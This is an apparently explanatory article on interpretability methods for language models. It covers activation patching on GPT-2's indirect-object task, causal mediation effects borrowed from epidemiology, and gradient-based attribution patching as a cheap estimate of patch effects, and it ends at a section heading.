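# Gradient-based estimates of component importance as approximations to causal mediation effects

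## Components, prompt pairs and activation patching

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps, and the people who build a network generally do not know which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by studying the computation. One of its standard tools is activation patching, in which researchers replace what one part of the network computed with what the same part computed on a different input, then measure how much the output changes. Gradient-based estimates of component importance use calculus to predict the result of every such replacement at once, with less computation than measuring each one.

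Activation patching needs a substitute in large models because each replacement takes a separate run of the model. Researchers can manage this in a small model with a few hundred parts to test. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion places to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, for a test of every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt. Averaging over many prompts requires repeating the whole sweep for each one.

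### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one vector per token position up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of a layer as two additions:

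h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the state that enters the layer, Attn is the layer's attention block, MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is its second block, and h″ is the state passed to the next layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so its final value is the original token vectors plus the output of every block.

Each attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, which gives one score per position. A softmax function turns these scores s into positive weights that add up to one, where the weight on position j is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all those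 positions. The head adds up the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much of each position's value the head moves to the current position.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the outputs by a second matrix to map them back to the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" only for the individual numbers the nonlinear function outputs.

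Before each block reads the stream, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A large addition to the stream therefore shrinks everything else in the normalized vector that later blocks read. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Newer models change the details (in Llama 3, for instance, groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 splits the MLP into many specialised ones), but the same terms apply.

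A component is any part of the model whose output a researcher can replace, such as an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a learned feature (a direction in the vector space that seems to represent one concept). Its activation is the value it takes on a particular input, whereas the model's weights stay the same for every input after training.

The same distinction applies to gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving how fast one number changes as another changes slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to weights to update those weights. Estimating the effect of a patch requires the gradient with respect to an activation. This is the rate at which the output changes when the activation shifts slightly and everything after it is recomputed, with the weights and prompt held fixed. Take a network with a single activation a = w·x and output m = a²/2. With weight w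 = 3 and input x = 2, the activation is 6. The slope of m with respect to a is 6, and with respect to w it is 12. If the input becomes 5, the slope with respect to a rises to 15 although no weight has changed, so an activation's gradient is specific to one run of the model.

### Patching on one sentence

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences such as this one:

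*When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to*

The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Patching needs a second prompt that differs from this clean one in a chosen detail. One option swaps the roles of the names, so that the right answer becomes "John":

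*When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to*

Another uses three different names, which leaves no right answer at all:

*When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the bag to*

Either can serve as the corrupted prompt. All the names are single tokens, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's activation.
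2. Pick one prompt as the base, and record the metric there, say the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the base prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored value from the other prompt, and let all later parts recompute.
4. Record the metric again and subtract the earlier value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component.

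δ is the new activation minus the old one, and Δ is the metric after the patch minus the metric before it. Exact patching measures Δ directly.

If the clean prompt is the base, the patch inserts a corrupted activation, which is called noising. A head that helps the model then has a negative Δ, because corrupting its activation lowers the score of "Mary". If the corrupted prompt is the base, the patch restores a clean activation, which is called denoising, and a helpful head has a positive Δ. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default.

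Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component because they measure different causal effects. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both do. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so noising finds A. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses it. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds A because restoring it is enough, and noising misses it because B still works. In denoising, a late component's clean activation also carries the effects of earlier clean components, so restoring one late neuron may bring back the answer even while the earlier heads that feed into it stay corrupted.

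Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt just swaps the names' roles, one name still occurs twice, so a component that only registers the repetition does the same thing in both runs and patching it changes nothing. Using three different names removes the repetition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that an important head in GPT-2 small, head 5 in layer 5, ranks second of all 144 heads under noising with three-name prompts but falls out of the top 26 when the corruption only swaps names.

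Some earlier work skipped the second prompt and added random noise to the token vectors. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against this when a matched prompt is available. The heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but under noise they split it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that guide them recovered about half of the lost logit difference under noise, and all of it with matched prompts.

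### The heads behind the answer

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. A head's label gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal its position |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
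| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that copied information to give the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
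| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more to the answer once the name movers are out of action |

The researchers did not expect to find the last group. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Only four of the group's eight heads behave much like name movers.

Later work often uses these 26 heads as a reference for testing faster methods, since few other behaviours in a real language model have been studied so closely by hand. The reference is imperfect. With all other heads disabled, the 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal had effects on the full model and the 26-head circuit that differed by up to 3.09 logits.

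### Metrics and replacement values

The metric has to compress the model's output into one number. Four choices are common:

- The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Researchers often rescale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run.
- The log probability is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer.
- The probability is that same quantity without the logarithm.
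- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole output distributions. With P for the clean run's probabilities and Q for the patched run's, it is the sum over all tokens of P·log(P/Q), and it is zero when the two agree.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the logit difference the most reliable metric. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of that stream, so a component that contributes one logit gets about the same score regardless of what the other components contribute. In contrast, two extra logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point, and log probability changes little once the model already assigns the answer a high probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally, whereas KL divergence would register the change. However,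 the logit difference can be misleading in denoising, because the corrupted run favours the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model lowers that answer's logit and so looks like an improvement.

Using probability as the metric can also cause a component to be missed. Zhang and Nanda denoised prompts with swapped roles, where the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 before any patch, so no harmful head could lower it by more than that. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, just short of their detection threshold of about −0.027. With three-name prompts, the starting probability was 0.0005, and both negative name movers went undetected using probability but were still detected using logit difference. Accuracy, the share of right answers, is even less suitable for gradient-based estimates because it changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

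The new activation does not have to come from a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, so δ is minus the old activation. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over some set of inputs. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, and suggest that later parts of the model rely on the average activation as a constant. They used means over three-name prompts built from the same sentence template, which keep the grammatical information but remove the identity and repetition of the names. Both methods can insert a value that no actual input would produce. A patch from a second prompt inserts a value that an actual input does produce, but the combination of that value with the rest of the run may still never occur on any input.

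### False positives and false negatives

An estimate of Δ can go wrong in two ways that matter in practice. A false positive is a component with a large estimate and a small true effect, and a false negative is one with a large true effect and a small estimate. How much each error matters depends on how the estimate is used. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the size of the gradient estimate, then work down the list with exact patches. A false positive wastes one run, but the exact patch reveals the error. A false negative is so far down the list that no one ever patches it, and nothing in the results shows that it is missing.

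False positives can use up the available exact patches. If only a thousand can be run, a thousand false positives at the top of the list would leave none for other components. Anyone who skips exact patching and relies on the estimates alone has no protection from false positives or false negatives.

The backup name movers are a different case, although the literature often calls them false negatives too. Several of them have a small Δ even under an exact patch, because the regular name movers are still active. A low gradient estimate for such a head correctly approximates the patch's effect, so a more accurate estimate would not reveal the head.

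## The causal effect a patch measures

Epidemiologists defined effects like the one a patch measures decades before anyone measured them in a language model. They wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, just as researchers who patch activations want to know how much of an input change's effect on the output passes through a component.

### Direct and indirect effects

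Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference between a patient's outcome with the drug and without it. The part that passes through the aspirin, the mediator, is the indirect effect. The direct effect is the part that reaches the outcome by every other route.

Separating direct from indirect effects is difficult. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that the most common method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give biased estimates. A trial that randomizes only the treatment cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions, even if every participant spends time both on and off the treatment. Also randomizing an intervention on the intermediate variable solves the problem only if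 the treatment and that variable never interact to cause the disease.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that still make sense when they do interact. Let Y(x, M(x′)) be a patient's outcome when the treatment is x and aspirin intake is whatever that patient would take under treatment x′, with 1 for treated and 0 for untreated. Then:

- Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
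- Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. "Natural" means that the patient's own behaviour determines the aspirin dose, not the experimenter. This can change the measured effect. If a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero. An experimenter who gave everyone aspirin would still find that the drug works.

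### From patients to prompts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). A change of prompt replaces the treatment, and a neuron or attention head replaces the aspirin. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that", and their metric was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".

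In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. A neuron's indirect effect is the proportional change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the neuron, at the position of the profession word, is set to its value on the "man" prompt. The direct effect is the proportional change when the prompt says "man" but the neuron is held at its "nurse" value.

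Over 2,873 prompts, the total effect averaged 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. The attention-head experiments used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", swapped "she" for "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Ten of the 144 heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144. For the top heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because nothing guarantees it in a nonlinear model.

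Medical researchers cannot measure these effects so simply. Y(0, M(1)) requires knowing how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated, and treating the patient to find out means that they are no longer untreated. Naimi et al. (2014) use the term "cross-world counterfactual" for such a quantity, since it combines two conditions that no patient is ever in at once. Researchers therefore have to infer it from different people, under assumptions. One of Pearl's sufficient conditions is that, among people with the same background characteristics, the aspirin a person would take if treated is independent of the outcome they would have untreated at any given aspirin level. In the simplest case, without confounding, the natural indirect effect is then

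Σ E(Y | untreated, z) · [P(z | treated) − P(z | untreated)],

where the sum runs over aspirin levels z.

None of this is necessary for a neural network, because activation patching combines the two conditions in a single run. Vig and colleagues point out that they can observe the outcome for the same sentence under any intervention, whereas a clinical trial shows each patient's outcome under only one. The effect for a given prompt pair can therefore be calculated directly, and researchers need statistics only to generalize from the pairs they tested to other prompts.

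### Four runs

Let Y(r, m) be the metric when the model runs on prompt r with the component's activation taken from prompt m, where 1 denotes the clean prompt and 0 the corrupted one. The four combinations of r and m give all the runs needed to define the causal effect of a patch.

| Run | Rest of the model | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1), the clean run | clean | clean |
| Y(1, 0), noising | clean | corrupted |
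| Y(0, 1), denoising | corrupted | clean |
| Y(0, 0), the corrupted run | corrupted | corrupted |

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what the component's clean activation adds when the rest is clean. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what it adds when the rest is corrupted. The pure direct effect (PDE) is what changing the rest adds while the component stays corrupted:

NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

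PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

PDE = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Noising therefore gives Δ = −NIE, and denoising gives Δ = PIE. The interaction effect (INT) uses all four runs:

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Adding PIE to INT cancels Y(0, 1) and Y(0, 0) and leaves Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), so NIE = PIE + INT. The total effect (TE) is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). Subtracting and adding Y(1, 0) splits it into NIE + PDE, and therefore

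TE = PIE + PDE + INT.

These identities hold for any function Y, however nonlinear.

Papers use different names for these effects. Pearl's natural indirect effect leaves the rest of the system untreated, so it is the PIE when the clean prompt is the treatment. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural" for the effect measured with the rest of the model on the clean prompt, because they consider noising the more common experiment. They take this convention from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who followed Robins and Greenland. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the conflict by calling both effects natural and distinguishing them as "pure" and "total".

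| Difference | Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Pearl | *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | NIE | Minus the natural indirect effect of changing clean to corrupted | Total natural indirect effect |
| Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | PIE | Natural indirect effect of changing corrupted to clean | Pure natural indirect effect |
| Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | PDE | Natural direct effect of changing corrupted to clean | Pure natural direct effect |

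In Pearl's terms, every patch measures a natural indirect effect, and noising and denoising differ only in the direction of the change. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. If the biased answer is the behaviour under study, the nurse prompt is the clean one and their patch is a noising patch.

### Two small examples

Let M be the component's value and B the value of everything else that affects the output. Both are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one.

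| | Y = MB | Y = M + B − MB |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Y(0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Y(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | 1 | 0 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 |
| PDE | 0 | 1 |
| INT | 1 | −1 |

The first function is an AND gate and the second an OR gate, the two cases Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain why noising and denoising disagree. In the AND gate, M matters only if B is present, so the total effect is entirely interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical version from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so Pearl's direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works. In the OR gate, M has its full effect when B is absent and none when B is present.

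Neither the NIE nor the PIE can serve as a component's share of the total effect. M and B have symmetrical roles, so in the AND gate each has an NIE of 1, and the two add up to twice the total effect. In the OR gate, both NIEs are 0. The PIEs are reversed, adding up to 0 for AND and 2 for OR. Approximation error doesn't cause these mismatches, since both functions are linear in M and a gradient taken in the base run would predict either patch exactly.

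INT also depends on the scale of the metric. Suppose the ratio of "he" to "she" starts at 1, restoring the component alone multiplies it by 5, restoring the rest alone multiplies it by 20, and restoring both multiplies it by 100. The logit difference is the logarithm of this ratio, so the two contributions add and INT is zero. If the metric is the ratio itself, INT is 100 − 20 − 5 + 1 = 76.

This affects how to read one of Vig and colleagues' results. They concluded that neurons in GPT-2 small act synergistically, because the separate effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, while patching them together gave an effect of 112. But an effect of 112 means the ratio is 113 times as high, which corresponds to a logit difference only 4.7 higher. If many neurons each added a little to the logit difference, with no interaction on that scale, their separate effects on the ratio would also add up to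 about 4.7. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over very different prompts, but the choice of metric could explain much of the gap.

### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured NIE and PIE for every attention head in several models. They used exact patches throughout, so their results contain no gradient error. For each task, they averaged both effects over prompt pairs and compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

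| Task | Difference between the prompts | Correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The gender cue changes, after Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year XXYY to the year XX" with a later year) | The start year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
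| IOI | Three different names replace the originals | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI with three-name prompts in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. A rank correlation weights the order of heads that hardly matter as heavily as the order of the top ones, so we can't conclude from these numbers alone that the ranking of the important heads changes.

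The researchers also proved a bound that helps explain the pattern. Let d_M be the component's clean output minus its corrupted output, and d_B the same difference for everything that bypasses the component. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the incoming residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Let Ψ be the metric as a function of the residual stream that the component writes to. Starting from the corrupted stream z′, the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram, and any point on it has the form

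g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + s·d_M + t·d_B), with s and t between 0 and 1.

NIE is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 with t at 1, and PIE is the same change with t at 0. INT is therefore the amount by which one slope changes as the other variable moves, added up over the parallelogram. This gives

INT = d_Mᵀ H̄ d_B and |INT| ≤ ‖d_M‖ · ‖d_B‖ · max‖∇²Ψ‖,

where H̄ is the average over the parallelogram of the Hessian ∇²Ψ, the matrix of second derivatives, and the maximum is the largest curvature found there. For Y = MB, both changes have length 1 and the curvature is 1, so the bound is 1, which is exactly the value of INT.

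INT must therefore be small when the two prompts produce similar activations or when the later layers are nearly linear between them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this to explain why Vig and colleagues found that effects were nearly additive in their attention experiments, where the prompts differed only in whether they used "she" or "he". But changing one word does not guarantee a small interaction, as the correlation of 0.603 for gender bias shows. The bound is also a worst case, so INT can be small even when the bound is large.

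Artificial test models can make the problem look smaller than it is. Researchers sometimes test interpretability methods on transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into model weights, so that they know the right answer in advance. INT was practically zero for every component and input pair in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects are additive. A method that does well on these models has therefore been tested on little of the interaction found in GPT-2.

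### Heads that each ranking misses

The disagreement affects important components, as the values for individual heads show. These values are in units of logit difference, averaged over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 small with three-name corruption. The ranks order all 144 heads from the most positive effect to the most negative.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
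| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

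Head 9.9 has the largest PIE of any head, because its clean output can supply "Mary" to a run where nothing else favors that name. Almost all of this effect disappears when the rest of the model is clean. The effect of head 9.6 changes sign, so corrupting this name mover in the clean run improves the model's answer on average. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers drop from ranks 4–12 under PIE to ranks 15–128 under NIE.

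Ranking by PIE misses a different set of heads. NIE ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26 (the size of the hand-found circuit), but PIE ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. These heads help direct the name movers' attention. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring that signal there leaves the name movers with no useful name to copy.

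### Whether to remove the interaction or report it

One argument for removing INT is that interpretability researchers usually want to describe what each component does by itself, and a score that depends on the state of the whole model does not describe this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description would have to control for interactions. They argue that only a full combinatorial or recursive search over components guarantees this, but such a search is infeasible for current models. Choosing more similar prompts shrinks INT but also makes some heads harder to detect. With swapped names, all four induction heads, including 5.5, fall out of the top 26 when heads are ranked by NIE.

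Another approach is to build a network whose components interact less. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, attach a new output module to a frozen network and train it to work through concepts that people can name, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft controller. One term in the training objective penalizes any gap between the combined effect of all concepts and the sum of their separate effects. This can make the new module easier to explain, but it does not show how components interact in a model that has already been trained.

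The case for reporting INT comes partly from medicine. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object to treating INT as a statistical nuisance, because it can correspond to a real process. In their simplified example, acid reflux damages the oesophagus, and the damage leads to cancer only if the reflux continues, because it heals when the reflux stops. The effect through the damage is therefore all interaction. Radiation damage to the gonads causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so the effect through that damage is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to know which kind of damage a patient has. Similarly, the large positive INT of head 3.0 indicates that its output is useful only in the right context.

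Reporting is the better choice, partly because PIE depends on the corrupted prompt just as NIE depends on the clean one, so neither is a property of the component alone. If the researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the new PIE is the old NIE with its sign reversed, while INT stays the same. Subtracting INT from NIE therefore replaces dependence on the clean prompt with dependence on the corrupted one. Reporting both requires only one more patched run per component, for a total of two, because all components share the clean and corrupted runs.

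### Doubts about exact patches

Some problems remain even when all four runs are measured, and a perfect estimate of Δ would have them too. One is that the result is specific to the prompt pairs used. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, PIE varies so much between pairs that its standard deviation exceeds the absolute value of its mean. Head 8.6, for instance, has a mean PIE of −0.02 but a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the mean is a poor guide to the effect on any one prompt. Mean ablation does not avoid this problem because, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues note, PIE and INT are undefined when the new activation does not come from an actual prompt.

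Later components can also compensate for a patch. If they replace most of what a head contributed, Δ correctly shows that the model can do without the head, but not whether the model normally uses it. Denoising helps reveal the role of head 9.9, whose PIE is large, but not that of backup head 11.2, whose NIE and PIE are both about −0.36. Head 11.2 appears harmful in both contexts, and its backup role shows up only when the researcher also patches the name movers.

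Researchers take a further risk when they patch a single feature by changing a component's activation along only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes only from the third number.

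An input of 1 gives hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the first activation from the second along only the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the first so that its projection on that direction matches the second's. This adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third number, even though the third number is unchanged. This happens because the first hidden number, which has no effect on the output, differs between the inputs, and patching along this direction turns that difference into a nonzero value for the second number, which can affect the output but is always zero without patching.

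The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues optimized a direction in the layer 8 MLP to make the model behave as if the first two names in an IOI sentence had traded places. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP, which should transfer at least as much information, raised it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores shrank the reduction to 13.5%, even though patching along the removed part alone had no effect.

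Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that a trained MLP really contains the information twice, in two parts that normally cancel, because similar cancelling pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. They acknowledge that this description is mathematically equivalent to their own, and that in their three-number example the choice of coordinates determines which direction counts as the real one. A direction they found in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same test. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after they removed the corresponding ignored part. The danger is therefore greatest for directions inside an MLP that someone has selected because patching them works.

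## Estimating every effect from one backward pass

When an activation changes only slightly, the metric changes at a nearly constant rate, and a single backward pass gives this rate for every component. Nanda proposed using these rates to predict the results of patches in the blog post *Attribution Patching*, which gave the method its name.

### The formula and the algorithm

Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, when everything before the component stays fixed and everything after it is free to change. A patch replaces a with a + δ, so its exact effect is

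Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point, using its value and slope there:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + remainder.

The dot product multiplies each slope in the gradient ∇M(a) by the change in the corresponding entry of a and adds up the results. Dropping the remainder, which comes from curvature, leaves the attribution patching estimate:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a)·δ.

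The earlier network has output m = a²/2, so the slope of m at an activation of 6 is 6. Patching in an activation of 6.3 raises m by 1.845, and the estimate is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Patching in an activation of 15 raises m by 94.5, but the estimate is 6 × 9 = 54.

A backward pass applies the chain rule step by step, from the metric back through the model. Training uses it to get gradients with respect to the weights, but the calculation produces gradients with respect to the activations along the way, and attribution patching keeps these.

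*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) defines a function that shows why one backward pass is enough for all components. Let F(t₁, …, t_N) be the metric in the base run when each component i is shifted by tᵢδᵢ. Patching component i alone means moving tᵢ from 0 to 1 while the other shifts stay at 0. The estimate for that patch is the partial derivative ∂F/∂tᵢ with all shifts at 0. All N estimates are therefore partial derivatives of F at the same point, so backpropagation computes them together.

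This definition adds δ to an activation, whereas patching replaces the activation. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same approximation to choose neurons to intervene on, treats adding and replacing as different kinds of intervention. They give the same result for a single patch, because the component's inputs have not changed and so a + δ equals the new value. They can differ when a researcher patches components in several layers at once, because a patch in an earlier layer changes the activation to which a later δ is added.

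In the pseudocode below, the source prompt supplies the activations that would be patched into the run on the base prompt.

```
source = run(source_prompt)      # forward pass, store all activations
base   = run(base_prompt)        # forward pass, store all activations
grad   = backward(metric(base))  # backward pass, store all gradients

for c in components:
    estimate[c] = sum(grad[c] * (source[c] - base[c]))
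```

The loop only subtracts, multiplies and adds stored numbers, so it takes little time compared with running the model. The metric only needs a nonzero gradient in the base run, which rules out KL divergence from the clean run when the clean run is the base.

Nanda counts a backward pass as about twice the work of a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so exact patching of every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, or about 30,000 times as much computation. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, and patching each of them would take nearly 700 million times as much computation as the gradient-based procedure.

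Nanda calls this kind of comparison somewhat unfair because researchers don't have to patch everything blindly. They could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. This works less well when an important neuron is in a layer whose total effect is small.

### The base run determines the effect

Noising and denoising measure different causal effects, and the gradient estimate inherits this difference. Let d be the component's clean activation minus its corrupted one. In noising, δ = −d and Δ = −NIE, so the two minus signs cancel. In denoising, δ = d and Δ = PIE. Therefore:

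NIE ≈ ∇M(clean)·d

PIE ≈ ∇M(corrupted)·d

where the brackets show the run in which the gradient is taken. The change in activation is the same in both formulas and only the gradient differs. Kramár and colleagues use the clean run, whereas Nanda mostly uses the corrupted run but notes that the method works equally well in either direction. Getting both estimates for every component takes only one more backward pass, because the two forward passes are the same.

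These estimates can be accurate even when the interaction is large, as in the AND gate, Y = MB, and the OR gate, Y = M + B − MB. M goes from 0 to 1, so d is 1 and the estimate equals the gradient with respect to M.

| | Y = MB | Y = M + B − MB |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to M | B | 1 − B |
| Its value in the clean run (B = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Exact NIE | 1 | 0 |
| Its value in the corrupted run (B = 0) | 0 | 1 |
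| Exact PIE | 0 | 1 |
| INT | 1 | −1 |

All four estimates are exact, although INT is as large as the total effect in both cases. The interaction means that the slope with respect to M depends on B, but B does not change during a patch.

The two gradient estimates can also differ when the true effects are equal. In the network with m = a²/2, let the clean activation be 15 and the corrupted one 6. Nothing bypasses the component, so INT is zero and both effects are 94.5. But the clean gradient gives an estimate of 15 × 9 = 135, and the corrupted gradient gives 6 × 9 = 54. A gap between the two estimates can therefore come from a real interaction or from approximation error, and we cannot tell which from the estimates alone.

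In a transformer, the error and the interaction depend on the same Hessian H of the metric with respect to the residual stream. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading part of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, which measures how much the slope changes as the component's own output moves. The INT formula from Vaidvanathan and colleagues pairs the component's change with the change in everything that bypasses it. Strong curvature in later layers can produce both error and interaction, but one can be large while the other is zero.

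Nanda warns that attribution patching breaks when a behaviour needs several features at once, but adds that exact patching of a single component breaks too, so a miss in such a case doesn't by itself show that the approximation is at fault. In the AND gate, a researcher who starts from the corrupted run can find M only by patching it together with B or by switching to the clean run.

### Edges, attention weights and zero ablation

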